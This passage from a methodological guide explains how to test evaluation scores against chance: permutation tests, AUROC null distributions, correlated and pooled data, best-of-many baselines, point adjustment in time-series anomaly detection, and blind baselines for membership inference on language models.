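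One can estimate the chance level by keeping the labels fixed, shuffling the system's own scores among the items, running the complete evaluation code, and averaging the results over many shuffles. Shuffling the real scores is better than drawing fresh random numbers because it preserves ties. If a system gives all 100 candidates the same score and the code resolves ties in favour of the correct one, every shuffle yields a perfect reciprocal rank, so the simulated chance level is 1.00 and the fault is obvious. Fresh random numbers would have no ties, so they would give a chance level of 0.052, and the system would seem to score about 20 times that.

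The standard error of the estimate is the standard deviation of a single shuffled result divided by the square root of the number of shuffles. For AP with ten positives in 100 items, 1,000 shuffles give a standard error of about 0.002 and 10,000 give 0.0005. Simulation is also an easy way to check a formula from the literature. The reciprocal rank of one correct candidate among 100 has a standard deviation of 0.117, so 10,000 shuffles estimate its mean with a standard error of about 0.001. That is precise enough to distinguish 0.052 from the 0.047 in the link-prediction appendix.

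## Testing whether a score exceeds chance

A detector with an AUROC of 0.65 on 10 positives and 90 negatives is above the chance level of 0.5. Luck could account for the difference if the null distribution for a test set of this size and composition spreads widely enough around 0.5.

### The null distribution of AUROC

For AUROC without tied scores, the spread has a simple formula. Rank all the items from the lowest score to the highest. If the scores have no connection with the labels, the ranks of the m positives are a random draw of m numbers from 1 to m+n, where n is the number of negatives. The variance of their sum is mn(m+n+1)/12. AUROC is this sum minus its smallest possible value, divided by mn, so its standard deviation under the null is

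√((m+n+1)/(12mn)).

With 10 positives and 90 negatives, the standard deviation of AUROC under the null hypothesis is √(101/10,800), or 0.097. An AUROC of 0.65 is 1.55 standard deviations above 0.5, which gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.06 under a normal approximation. This is the Mann–Whitney test, also called the Wilcoxon rank-sum test. *Powerful statistical inference for nested data using sufficient summary statistics* (2017) points out that the null distribution is the same however the scores are distributed, and requires only that the observations be independent and identically distributed.

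The formula becomes unreliable on very small test sets and when many scores are tied. For the six statements in the earlier example, it gives a p-value of 0.08, while the exact value is 2/15, or 0.13. A detector that outputs only yes or no produces many ties. If it flags 10 of 100 items, including three of the ten positives, its AUROC is 0.61. The formula gives a p-value of 0.13, but only 6% of random sets of ten flags contain three or more positives.

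### The permutation test, step by step

A permutation test avoids both problems and works for any metric. The steps are:

1. Run the detector once and store the score of every test item. These scores stay fixed.
2. Compute the metric with the true labels.
3. Shuffle the labels among items that would be interchangeable if the scores had no connection with the labels. Compute the metric again with the same code.
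4. Repeat step 3 S times and count the shuffles whose result equals or exceeds the observed one. Call this number b.
5. Report p = (b+1)/(S+1).

The result applies to one finished detector that the evaluator chose in advance. The evaluator needs a different null when picking the best of several attempts, or when asking what a detector would have learned from shuffled training labels.

Many programs compute b/S instead, which Phipson and Smyth (2010) show is wrong in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*. If the scores carry no information, the observed result is equally likely to take any rank among the S+1 results, so it ranks in the top b+1 with probability (b+1)/(S+1). Phipson and Smyth trace the error to the bootstrap, which led researchers to treat a p-value as an unknown quantity to estimate. The ratio b/S is an unbiased estimate of the ideal p-value, but using it produces too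 many false positives. With 20 shuffles and a threshold of 0.05, an uninformative detector passes 2/21 of the time, or 9.5%.

With 1,000 shuffles the rate at that threshold is 5.1%, an excess that hardly matters for a single test but matters a great deal when screening thousands of candidates. In an example from Phipson and Smyth, a researcher tests 30,000 genes, none of which has any effect, with 1,000 shuffles each. About 30 of them get a p-value of exactly zero, so they remain significant after any correction for multiple testing.

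The smallest p-value the correct formula can give is 1/(S+1), which is 0.01 for 99 shuffles and 0.0001 for 9,999. More shuffles also reduce the estimate's standard error, which near 0.05 is about 0.007 with 999 shuffles and 0.002 with 9,999. But the six test statements have only fifteen possible labelings, so even a perfect detector gets a p-value of 1/15, or 0.067, however many shuffles the evaluator runs.

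### What a bootstrap interval answers

A bootstrap draws items from the test set with replacement, keeping each item's score and label together. The middle 95% of the AUROCs from many such samples forms an approximate confidence interval, a range of true AUROCs reasonably compatible with the data. The permutation test instead estimates how often a detector with no information would reach an AUROC at least as high as the observed one.

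The two spreads differ because the variability of an AUROC depends on its true value. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, give the general variance for a true AUROC of A:

[A(1−A) + (m−1)(Q₁−A²) + (n−1)(Q₂−A²)] / (mn).

Q₁ is the probability that two random positives both outscore a random negative, and Q₂ is the probability that a random positive outscores two random negatives. For an uninformative score without ties, both are 1/3 and the expression reduces to the null formula. When the AUC is not 0.5, Q₁ and Q₂ depend on the score distributions, so the evaluator has to estimate them or assume a shape for the distributions.

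In Hanley and McNeil's example, one reader rated 109 CT images on a five-point scale, and 51 of the patients had a disease. The AUROC was 0.893 with a standard error of 0.032. Under the null, the AUROC for the same ratings would have a standard deviation of 0.053. For the detector with an AUROC of 0.65, the standard error and the null standard deviation are almost equal. If the scores follow exponential distributions, one of the shapes Hanley and McNeil consider, the detector's standard error is 0.099 and its 95% interval runs from 0.46 to 0.84. That interval is more informative than "p = 0.06" because it includes the AUROCs of both a useless detector and a fairly good one.

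Bootstrap intervals fail at a metric's extremes. If ten positives all outscore every negative, they also do so in every resample, so the interval is a single point at 1.00, even though ten positives are too few to establish perfect separation.

A permutation test assumes that the scores are independent of the labels, which is a stronger assumption than a true AUROC of 0.5. For example, a detector might score each positive either above all the negatives or below all of them, with equal probability. Its true AUROC is 0.5, even though extreme scores identify the positives. With ten positives, its AUROC has a standard deviation of 0.158, compared with 0.097 under independence, and it passes the usual 5% test 17% of the time. Rejecting independence is correct here, but concluding that positives tend to score higher would be a mistake.

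*Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests* (2020) addresses this problem for comparisons of a model's AUROC between two groups of people. If the groups share an AUROC but differ in other ways, the shuffled results may have the wrong variance. The paper divides the statistic by its estimated standard error, both in the real data and in every shuffle, which makes the test valid in large samples. *Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney Test of No Group Discrimination* (2025) uses an AUROC of 0.5 itself as the null hypothesis and derives the large-sample distribution with a variance estimated from the data. The same derivation works for any value, so an evaluator can also test whether a detector's AUROC exceeds a required minimum such as 0.7.

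### Which labels may change places

Only step 3 of the permutation test requires judgment. Two labels may be swapped only if swapping them would leave the data equally likely under the null.

For a search ranker, shuffle relevance labels only among the documents for the same query. Shuffling across queries would change the number of relevant documents per query, and so the chance level of most metrics. For a reward model, shuffle labels only within each prompt. If each prompt has two answers, this is the same as tossing a fair coin to decide which one counts as preferred. The earlier reward model got three of four pairs right. Four fair coin tosses give three or more heads with probability 5/16, so the model's p-value is 0.31.

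A permutation test has to keep correlated items together, like the coin tosses permuted in blocks of two. Suppose a test set has 20 conversations, ten deceptive and ten honest, and the evaluator cuts each into ten passages. The detector reacts to some trait of the whole conversation, such as its tone, and gives all ten passages the same score. Its AUROC is 0.65.

| What the evaluator shuffles | Positives and negatives | Null standard deviation | One-sided p |
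|---|---|---|---|
| Single passages | 100 and 100 | 0.041 | 0.0001 |
| Whole conversations | 10 and 10 | 0.132 | 0.13 |

Shuffling passages individually treats 20 independent observations as 200. The overstatement is still serious when the correlation is weaker. With k passages per conversation and a correlation of ρ between their scores, the variance is roughly 1 + (k−1)ρ times what the simple formula gives. Accounting for a correlation of 0.2 raises the p-value from 0.0001 to about 0.014.

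If only some passages in each conversation are deceptive, the evaluator can also shuffle labels within conversations to test whether the detector can locate the deceptive passages. Shuffling whole conversations tests whether it can identify which conversations contain deception, and a detector can pass either test and fail the other.

Time series have no natural units to shuffle. For example, a monitor might score each of the 200 steps in an AI agent's run, and something goes wrong for 20 consecutive steps. The monitor raises an alarm for 20 consecutive steps, overlapping the incident for ten of them, and gets an AUROC of 0.72. Shuffling single steps produces an overlap of ten or more steps about once in a million tries. But the run contains only one incident and one alarm, and because both are long, it would not be very surprising for them to overlap by chance.

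A circular shift preserves both stretches. The evaluator shifts the whole series of labels by a random number of steps, and labels that run off the end reappear at the beginning. Of the 200 possible positions, 21 give an overlap of at least ten, so the p-value is 0.105. Circular shifts assume that the start and end of a run are alike. If incidents tend to come late, a monitor that only counts steps can pass the test. With many runs of equal length, the evaluator can prevent this by swapping whole label series between runs, because each label then keeps its position in time.

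Weather forecasters have the same difficulty, since a wet day makes another wet day more likely. *Assessing the Skill of Yes/No Forecasts for Markov Observations*, by Briggs and Ruppert, defines skill for sequences in which each outcome depends on the previous one. Skill is improvement over the best naive prediction, which depends on the base rate and on the loss assigned to each kind of error. In a persistent series, predicting "same as yesterday" is often much harder to beat than predicting from the base rate alone.

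### Pooling groups with different base rates

Results can also be misleading when the items are independent but come from groups with different base rates, like the earlier statements about medicine and geography. Suppose a test set combines 100 messages from a website with a base rate of 40% and 100 from another with a base rate of 5%. A detector recognizes only the website and gives messages from the first site the higher score.

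Within each site, all the scores are tied and the AUROC is 0.5. On the pooled set, the 45 positives and 155 negatives form 6,975 pairs:

| Positive from | Negative from | Pairs | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First site | Second site | 3,800 | 1 |
| Second site | First site | 300 | 0 |
| Same site | Same site | 2,875 | 1/2 |

The total credit is 5,237.5, which gives an AUROC of 0.75. This is almost six standard deviations above chance when all 200 labels are shuffled together. Shuffling the labels within each site gives 0.75 every time, so the p-value for that test is 1.

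Pooling can also reverse a comparison. If a detector has an AUROC of 0.70 on each site, and each class has the same score distribution on both sites, its AUROC on the pooled set is also 0.70. This is lower than the pooled AUROC of the detector that reads only the website's name.

The classic account of this trap comes from meteorology. *Measuring forecast skill* (Hamill and Juras, 2006) describes a hypothetical planet with two islands. Each day's maximum temperature is a random draw from a normal distribution, with a mean of +α on one island and −α on the other. Each forecast is drawn from the same distribution as the local weather, independently of the actual temperature. Over 40,000 simulated days per island, the pooled scores for predicting temperatures above zero showed positive skill, which increased with α. At α = 1 the pooled AUROC works out at about 0.84, although the forecasts contain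 no information beyond the local climate.

Hamill noticed the problem when a five-day wind forecast looked far more skilful than his experience suggested. He and Juras also measured it in 25 winters of real precipitation forecasts for the United States, using the equitable threat score, a measure for yes-or-no forecasts on which random forecasts score zero. The score was about 0.415 when they pooled all the forecasts. When they divided the country into six categories by how often rain was heavy enough to count as a yes, scored each category separately and averaged the results, it was about 0.28.

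Hamill and Juras's main remedy is to compute the metric within each group and average the results, weighted by the number of items. For the two websites, this average is noisy because the second site has only five positives. With equal weights, the average AUROC has a null standard deviation of 0.073. Weighting each site by its number of positive–negative pairs reduces this to 0.054, but gives the first site 83% of the weight. Hamill and Juras also suggest redefining the event so that its base rate is the same everywhere, such as a temperature above the local median. They also suggest running a forecast without skill through the scoring code to check that it gets the expected result, a precaution that suits any evaluation.

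Real detectors usually combine information about group membership with genuine signal, and shuffling labels within groups can separate the two. In *Using permutations to assess confounding in machine learning applications for digital health*, Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2018) trained classifiers to recognize Parkinson's disease from the way people walked while carrying a smartphone. The patients were older than the healthy participants, and age changes how people walk. The classifiers had AUROCs above 0.81. When the researchers shuffled the diagnoses within six groups defined by age and sex, retraining the classifiers each time, the AUROCs centred on about 0.7, so much of the apparent success came from age and sex. Mapping the observed result from this null distribution onto the ordinary one gave an estimated AUROC of about 0.66 for the disease signal alone. In a matched subset with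 patients and controls of similar ages, the shuffled results centred on 0.5.

The observed AUROC can also fall inside the within-group null distribution. In *Using permutations to detect, quantify and correct for confounding in machine learning*, Chaibub Neto (2018) simulated a disease that did not affect the measurements but was associated with a confounder that did. The classifier reached an AUROC of about 0.75, but the within-group shuffle gave a p-value of 0.59.

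A within-group shuffle accounts only for the groups that the evaluator defines, and if those groups are too broad, it underestimates how much of the score the grouping variable can explain. In the Parkinson's data, dividing age into two bands gave a much lower null score than dividing it into four, and adding a fifth band made no further difference.

### Comparing two systems

Suppose one detector has an AUROC of 0.70 on the 10 positives and 90 negatives, and another has 0.65. Against chance, their p-values are 0.02 and 0.06. These tests don't show that the first detector is better, even though only its result is significant at 5%, because neither test compared the two detectors.

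The comparison should use the same items for both detectors and account for the correlation between their AUROCs, which arises because an item that is hard for one is often hard for the other. If the two AUROCs were independent, the standard error of their 0.05 difference would be 0.138. With a correlation of 0.8, it is 0.062. This gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.4, so these data don't show which detector is better.

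A permutation test for a difference in AUROC between two systems keeps the labels fixed and swaps the systems' ranks. The evaluator converts each system's scores to ranks, tosses a coin for each item to decide whether to swap the two systems' ranks on it, and recomputes the difference in AUROC. Correlated items, such as passages from the same conversation, share one coin toss. DeLong and colleagues' 1988 method is a faster alternative for large samples. It computes the share of negatives that each positive outscores and the share of positives that outscore each negative. The variances and covariances of these shares give the standard error of the difference. *Comparison of ROC curves*, a manual page for the statistics program MedCalc, includes this method for comparing two to six AUROCs from the same cases.

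A paired test can also detect a difference that separate error bars miss. Suppose two reward models judge the same 1,000 pairs of answers, and one gets 720 right and the other 700. If we treat the results as independent samples, the difference has a p-value of about 0.3. But if the models disagree on only 60 pairs, the first must be right on 40 of them and the second on 20. If the models were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would occur a little more than 1% of the time. The paired test ignores the other 940 pairs, where both models are right or both are wrong, because they don't show which model is better.

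Correlated errors also mean that agreement between systems is weak evidence that either is right. Ekstrøm, Gerds and colleagues (2015), in *Sequential rank agreement methods for comparison of ranked lists*, used four statistical methods to rank genes by their association with a type of leukaemia, then compared the agreement between the four lists with two nulls. One null shuffled each list independently, and the other shuffled the diagnoses and ran all four methods again. The lists agreed more under the second null because the methods tended to pick out the same genes even when the associations were spurious. Shuffling the lists independently would therefore make it too easy to show that two detectors agree more than they would by chance.

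### How many positives a test needs

A test can miss a real effect, and usually does when there are few positives. Power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size. The table gives the approximate power of a one-sided test at the 5% level for a detector with a true AUROC of 0.65, again assuming exponential score distributions.

| Positives | Negatives | AUROC needed for p < 0.05 | Power |
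|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95 | 0.72 | 31% |
| 10 | 90 | 0.66 | 46% |
| 10 | 990 | 0.65 | 50% |
| 20 | 180 | 0.61 | 71% |
| 50 | 50 | 0.60 | 84% |
| 50 | 450 | 0.57 | 96% |

With 10 positives and 90 negatives, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.65 fails the test more than half the time. Collecting 900 more negatives barely helps, because with m positives the null standard deviation can't fall below √(1/(12m)), which is 0.091 for m = 10. Replacing 40 of the 90 negatives with positives raises the power to 84%. The expected AUROC stays the same if the new positives resemble the old ones, but average precision and F1 no longer describe performance at the original base rate.

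The counts in the table are of independent items. Fifty deceptive passages from five conversations may provide little more power than five positives do.

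## Allowing for repeated attempts and lenient metrics

Evaluators often try several prompts, random seeds, network layers or thresholds and report the best result. The null model should then be the best of the same number of random attempts. As a single attempt, the detector with an AUROC of 0.65 on 10 positives and 90 negatives had a p-value of about 0.06. If it was the best of 20 attempts, however, its AUROC is below 0.68, the average for the best of 20 useless detectors. That average is 0.68 because the null standard deviation for this test set is 0.097, and the largest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution averages 1.87 standard deviations above the mean.

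### The best of t random classifiers

For accuracy, Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, derive the expected maximum exactly. Let F(k) be the probability that one random classifier gets at most k of n items right, which the binomial distribution supplies. If t classifiers guess independently, all of them get at most k right with probability F(k)^t. The best one therefore gets exactly k right with probability F(k)^t − F(k−1)^t, and its expected accuracy is

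(1/n) × Σ k × [F(k)^t − F(k−1)^t], summed over k from 0 to n.

When two coin-flippers each answer two yes-or-no items, F(0) is 1/4, F(1) is 3/4 and F(2) is 1. The better of the two therefore gets none right with probability 1/16, one with probability 8/16 and both with probability 7/16. Its expected accuracy is 0.69, compared with 0.50 for a single coin-flipper. For ten coin-flippers on 100 balanced items, the formula gives an expected best accuracy of 0.577.

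| Attempts | Accuracy, 100 balanced items | Accuracy, 1,000 balanced items | AUROC, 10 positives and 90 negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| 200 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.76 |

These are averages, so the best of t random attempts beats them about half the time. A significance test requires the tail probability. If a single random attempt reaches the observed score with probability p, the best of t does so with probability 1 − (1−p)^t. For example, a single attempt at guessing by coin flip gets 60 or more of 100 items right 2.8% of the time, while the best of ten attempts does so 25% of the time. At the 0.05 significance level, a single attempt needs 59 correct answers and the best of ten needs 64.

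Yauney and Mimno applied the maximum random baseline to six language models of about 7 billion parameters, compressed to make the setting hard, on 16 tasks with at most 200 items each. They tried up to 200 choices of worked examples for the prompt and kept the best. The best prompt beat the usual random baseline in 255 of 288 experiments, but 56 of those (22%) fell short of the maximum random baseline. When they rechecked published results from other studies of prompt choice, between 3% and 10% of the apparent successes also fell short of it. Readers usually can't do this check themselves. In a sample of 20 papers from a 2023 conference, three explicitly reported the maximum over several prompts, and only one of these included the number of times the validation set was used.

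### Correlated attempts

The formula assumes independent guesses, but a model tends to make the same mistakes across different prompts. If ten prompts yield identical answers, they count as one attempt, and the chance level is 0.50 rather than 0.58. The maximum random baseline is therefore somewhat too strict for similar prompts, and a result below it may still be better than chance.

The permutation test can account for the correlation if, after each shuffle of the labels, the evaluator computes the metric for all t attempts and records only the highest value. The evaluator therefore has to save the scores from the discarded attempts.

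Results at different thresholds on the same scores are especially strongly correlated, so entering the number of thresholds as t would make the baseline far too high. The evaluator should instead run the same threshold search on random scores. For the earlier list of five documents, two of them relevant, flagging the top two of a random ranking gives an average F1 of 0.40, and flagging everything gives 0.57. Choosing the best threshold for each random ranking raises the average to 0.70.

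Such searches are common in work on time-series anomaly detection, which looks for abnormal stretches in data such as server loads or spacecraft readings. *Supervision Recovery for Time Series Anomaly Detection via Context-Anchored Pairing* (2026) tries 1,500 thresholds on each test series and uses the test labels to pick the best one for each metric. *Have an LLM Write Your Anomaly Detector* (2026) also reports the best attainable value under one of its two protocols. It treats all methods alike, which makes the comparison fairer, but the chance level is still higher than with a threshold fixed in advance.

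A result and its baseline can be mismatched even when the number of attempts is public. In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) compare ways of testing language models during training. One option scores each task by its best prompt, and most of the Norwegian tasks have four to six prompts. Their measure of distance from chance subtracts the ordinary random baseline, which doesn't account for choosing among prompts. On 100 balanced items, the best of five independent coin-flippers has an average accuracy of 0.56, so a model at chance could appear to beat the baseline. They also found two evaluation setups that ranked six models in largely opposite orders. A developer who picked the setup after seeing the results would add another round of selection.

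Selection can also happen before a model reaches a public ranking. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) studied Chatbot Arena, which ranks language models by users' votes between pairs of answers. The site let some companies test several variants privately and publish only the one they preferred. In a simulation, testing ten variants raised the highest score by about 100 points. Experiments on the live site showed that submitting several copies of the same model can also give an advantage.

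### Point adjustment

Some metrics are so lenient that random scores do well on the first attempt. The best-known case is point adjustment, which was the default in time-series anomaly detection for years. If a detector flags at least one point in an anomalous segment, point adjustment counts every point in the segment as detected before computing precision, recall and F1. The reasoning is that one alarm is enough to make an operator look.

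*Evaluation Strategy of Time-series Anomaly Detection with Decay function* (Gim and Min, 2023) gives formulas for random scores. If a detector flags each point with probability q, it misses a whole segment of L points with probability (1−q)^L, so its adjusted recall is R = 1 − (1−q)^L. With a base rate of π, its precision is Rπ / [Rπ + q(1−π)].

Suppose 5% of all points are anomalous, in segments of 500 points, and the detector flags 1% of points at random. Without adjustment, its recall is 0.01, its precision is 0.05 and its F1 is 0.017. With adjustment, its recall is 0.993, its precision is 0.84 and its F1 is 0.91. If the segments are ten points long and the base rate is the same, random flagging reaches an adjusted F1 of at most 0.37, whatever share of points it flags. The chance level therefore depends on segment length as well as the base rate, because random flags are more likely to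 hit a longer segment.

*Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* (2021) showed that random scores could match the best published methods under this protocol. Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, obtained an F1 of 0.891 for random scores in a synthetic check. Gim and Min compared random scores with three neural detectors on data from a Mars rover, where 10.5% of the points are anomalous:

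| Detector | F1 | F1 with point adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.191 | 0.907 |
| USAD | 0.229 | 0.760 |
| GDN | 0.205 | 0.829 |
| Anomaly Transformer | 0.191 | 0.943 |

Anomaly Transformer ranks first with adjustment, but its unadjusted F1 is 0.190, the same as flagging every point would give. Random scores also beat USAD and GDN on satellite data, though not on data from a water-treatment plant. The water-treatment figures may be unreliable, because USAD and GDN score lower with adjustment than without it, which is impossible at a fixed threshold.

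Two stricter versions limit the credit for a lucky hit. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) describes one that counts a segment only if the detector flags a point within the segment's first k steps. With k = 10, the best F1 for random scores in the example falls from above 0.9 to about 0.37. The other, PA%K, adjusts a segment only if the detector flags at least K% of it. A random detector can still meet this threshold on long segments if it flags slightly more than K% of all points. At K = 20, its F1 is then roughly 0.5 if 10.5% of points are anomalous, but only about 0.03 if 0.34% are. On the rover data, random scores reached 0.475 under PA%K, level with USAD and ahead of the other two detectors. PA%K therefore protects well against random detectors only when anomalies are rare.

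Researchers still use point adjustment. *Detecting the Undetectable* (2026) reports point-adjusted results alongside plain F1 and a version of PA%K, but acknowledges that point adjustment can overestimate performance.

### The 2026 stress test of the replacement metrics

In July 2026, Lyu tested 11 replacements for point-adjusted F1 against detectors with no information. The main data were 250 series, each with one anomaly that was typically 101 points long, and the median base rate was 0.34%. For each series and metric, the reference was the best score among six real detectors. A metric counted as inflated on a series if the best of N uninformative attempts reached 90% of that reference.

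| Metric | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 41 attempts | Median score of one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation-F1 | 11% | 60% | 98% | 0.68 |
| AUROC | 4% | 25% | 60% | 0.50 |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 2% | 5% | 8% | 0.006 |

Affiliation-F1 gives credit for alarms close in time to an anomaly. Under this metric, a detector whose alarms were off by four times the usual anomaly length still matched at least 98% of the reference on the median series. Lyu concludes that the replacements are reliable for a single attempt, and recommends precision-recall metrics to anyone worried about selection.

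Other evidence supports the ordering for single attempts. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection*, averaged the scores of random and real detectors on different data. Random detectors scored 0.59 on affiliation-F1 against 0.84 for real ones, 0.51 against 0.87 on AUROC, and 0.06 against 0.71 on precision-recall area. Because these are averages, they don't show what happens when somebody reports the maximum.

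The audit is a single-author preprint, and its reference detectors are an in-house pool of six classical methods. A weak pool would make 90% of the best score easy to reach. This probably doesn't explain the results for affiliation-F1 and AUROC, because the real detectors scored 0.97 to 1.00 on the series where random attempts reached that threshold, so better detectors could hardly have scored higher. For precision-recall area, the median reference score was only 0.51, so a stronger pool would probably lower the 8% rate further. The rates also vary between benchmarks. With 41 attempts, AUROC was inflated on only 18% of the series in a set of server measurements. On another benchmark, NAB, a precision-recall metric that tolerates imprecise anomaly boundaries was inflated on 25%.

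The 41 attempts are a mixture: ten series of independent noise, ten random walks, ten single spikes, ten periodic spike trains and one constant. The random walks are the main reason the best attempt reaches a high AUROC. With independent noise, 101 anomalous points give a null standard deviation of about 0.029, so the best of 41 such attempts would average only 0.56. A random walk changes slowly, so all 101 points get similar scores and the anomaly behaves like a single positive. Its AUROC can fall almost anywhere between 0 and 1. If every value were equally likely, the best of ten walks would average 0.91, close to the median of 0.90 that Lyu reports for the best uninformative attempt. Real detectors often produce smooth scores too, so the warning applies to them, but the rates at 10 and 41 attempts are specific to this mixture.

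The audit also picks the best attempt separately for each series. A researcher who chooses one seed for the whole benchmark gains much less, because good and bad luck on different series largely cancel out. Under the same assumption of equally likely values, the mean AUROC over 250 series has a standard deviation of 0.018, and the best of 41 seeds would average about 0.54. Averaging over series helps less with affiliation-F1, because a typical random attempt already scores 0.68.

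Lyu's explanation for why precision-recall area resists inflation is wrong as stated. Lyu calls the metric "floored" at the base rate and writes that a random score's precision "cannot exceed the base rate", but a random ranking that happens to put a lone positive first has an average precision of 1. Random scores do have a low mean and a small spread on this metric when anomalies are rare. In the audit, the median area rose from 0.006 for one random attempt to 0.03 for the best of 41. That is still far below what the real detectors achieved, which is why so few series count as inflated, but it is about nine times the base rate. An evaluator who compared a weak detector's 0.03 with the base rate would see a large improvement over chance, although the best of 41 uninformative attempts does equally well.

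### Disclosure and held-out data

Anyone who reports the best of several attempts should state how many they made, including abandoned ones, and what rule they used to choose the best. They should say whether they chose once for the whole benchmark or separately for each task or series. The mean over all attempts is also worth reporting, because its chance level is the same as that of a single attempt.

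A held-out set removes the need for a special baseline. The evaluator chooses the best attempt on one set of items and reports its score on another. If ten coin-flippers label 100 balanced items in each set, the one with the best score on the first set will average 0.58 there and 0.50 on the second. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) stresses that separate sets are necessary even when nobody trains the model, because the bias comes from choosing and evaluating on the same data.

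The maximum random baseline can help an evaluator decide when to use the held-out set. Yauney and Mimno split each task 100 times, chose the best of 200 prompts on three-quarters of the items, and tested it on the rest. The chosen prompt beat chance on the held-out items 73% of the time. Beating the maximum baseline during selection predicted this with an AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.67 for beating the usual baseline. The usual baseline was slightly more accurate (82% against 79%), but it predicted success in nearly every case and so gave many false positives.

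The held-out data must also be free of the luck that influenced the choice. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) chooses a prompt from its results on all random seeds but one and evaluates it on the remaining seed. This removes luck that comes from the seed, but if every seed uses the same test items, a prompt that happens to suit those items keeps its advantage. Similarly, passages from one conversation should all go into the same set. If an evaluator tries five finalists on the held-out set and reports the best, that set has become a selection set, and the null for the result is also the best of five.

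## Checking detectors against baselines that lack the relevant information

A detector can beat chance on held-out data on the first attempt and still not detect what its developers say it detects. Suppose a detector is meant to identify books in a language model's training data, and an evaluator tests it on 500 old books that were in the data and 500 recent ones that weren't. The detector responds only to old-fashioned wording, but it gets an AUROC of 0.90. Shuffling the labels brings the AUROC down to about 0.5, but the same would happen if the detector had found real traces of training, because shuffling breaks every link between texts and labels. Retraining the detector on random labels has the same limitation. The tiny p-value from the shuffling test is correct, but it doesn't show where the signal comes from.

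An evaluator who suspects that a detector relies on a shortcut can sometimes shuffle labels only among items that share the shortcut feature, as with the detector that recognized only the website. That fails here because every old book was in the training data and no recent one was, so shuffling labels within either age group changes nothing.

The alternative is a blind baseline, which lacks the information that the tested method supposedly uses but may use everything else. The developers of the book detector say that its score draws on the language model, so a blind baseline for it uses the text of the books and never queries the model. If the baseline also reaches 0.90, the detector's result on this test set can't support their claim, because the score to beat is 0.90 rather than 0.5.

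### Membership inference

Membership inference means guessing whether a text was in a model's training data. Texts from the training data are called members, and the methods are called attacks because they come from privacy research. People also use them to look for copyrighted works or leaked test questions. Most attacks on language models start from the probability the model assigns to the text, since training on a text tends to raise that probability.

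The clean way to evaluate a membership inference attack is to withhold a random part of the data before training. Outsiders can't do this with a finished model, so many researchers have collected non-members afterwards. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, examined eight datasets built this way. On all eight, a rule that never queried a model scored higher than the best published attack. In the table, TPR is the true-positive rate at the stated false-positive rate (FPR).

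| Dataset | Members and non-members | Metric | Best attack | Blind rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Wikipedia event pages from before 2017 and after 2022 | TPR at 5% FPR | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | Books memorized by GPT-3 and books from 2023 on | AUROC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Temporal Wiki | Wikipedia text from before March 2020 and after August 2023 | AUROC | 0.796 | 0.799 |
| Temporal arXiv | Papers from before July 2020 and from August 2020 | AUROC | 0.745 | 0.753 |
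| arXiv, all against one month | Papers from before March 2023 and from that month | TPR at 1% FPR | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv, month against month | Papers from February and March 2023 | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| LAION-MI | Images with English captions and with translated ones | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Gutenberg | Old books put online before and after February 2019 | TPR at 1% FPR | 18.8% | 55.1% |

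The simplest rule extracts every date in a text and predicts membership if the latest one is before 2023. On WikiMIA this identifies 52% of the members, more than the best attack does. The 94.7% comes from a bag-of-words classifier, which counts the words in a text and learns which ones are typical of members. For very low false-positive rates, Das and colleagues searched part of the data for short strings that occur far more often in members than in non-members, then flagged any text in the rest of the data that contained one.

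Some of these differences have nothing to do with content. Project Gutenberg changed the ending of its web links from .htm to .html, so a link's ending helps to show when the book was added. Despite careful efforts to match the two groups in LAION-MI, the non-members' captions were machine-translated, and the translation program never outputs certain characters that untranslated captions contain.

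On three datasets the margin is less than one percentage point, and the comparison has no error bars. On BookMIA, the classifier's AUROC falls to 0.803, below the best attack, if no author appears in both its training and its test portion. The blind classifiers also learned from labeled members and non-members, which several of the attacks did not. The table therefore doesn't establish that counting words is the better attack, but it does show that success on these datasets doesn't require any access to the model, since even a tie would have been enough to show that.

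### Random splits and matched texts

Some later evaluations have made the blind baseline a preliminary check. *FiMMIA* (2025), on attacks against multimodal models, first trains simple classifiers on features of the data and treats their score as the minimum any attack should beat. Most of the recent datasets it checked failed this check badly, so its own experiments use random splits. *Excess Separability* (2026), on detecting leaked test questions, concludes that reported success on language models comes largely from how evaluators built the two sets, and that the signal under random splits is small.

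*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gets a nearly random split without training anything. Developers shuffle their data before training, and some publish the order along with checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. For any checkpoint, texts used earlier count as members and those used later as non-members, so which group a text falls into depends only on the shuffle. On the Pythia models, four kinds of blind classifier scored between 0.490 and 0.505. Six published attacks on five model sizes scored between 0.487 and 0.513, and none was significantly above 0.5.

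That result rules out a strong signal but not a weak one. With 1,000 texts of each kind, the AUROC has a standard deviation of 0.013 under the null, so an attack needs an AUROC of about 0.521 to pass a one-sided test at 5%. The simplest attack, which uses only the model's average error on the text, scored 0.513 on three of the five sizes. If that were its true AUROC, an evaluator would need about 6,100 texts of each kind for an 80% chance of distinguishing it from chance performance.

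One other apparent success could be due to chance. An attack called MoPe caught 2.5% of the members of the smallest model's training data at a false-positive rate of 1%, the best result among 30 combinations of attack and model. A single random ranking would do that well a little under 1% of the time, but the best of 30 independent random rankings would do so about 22% of the time.

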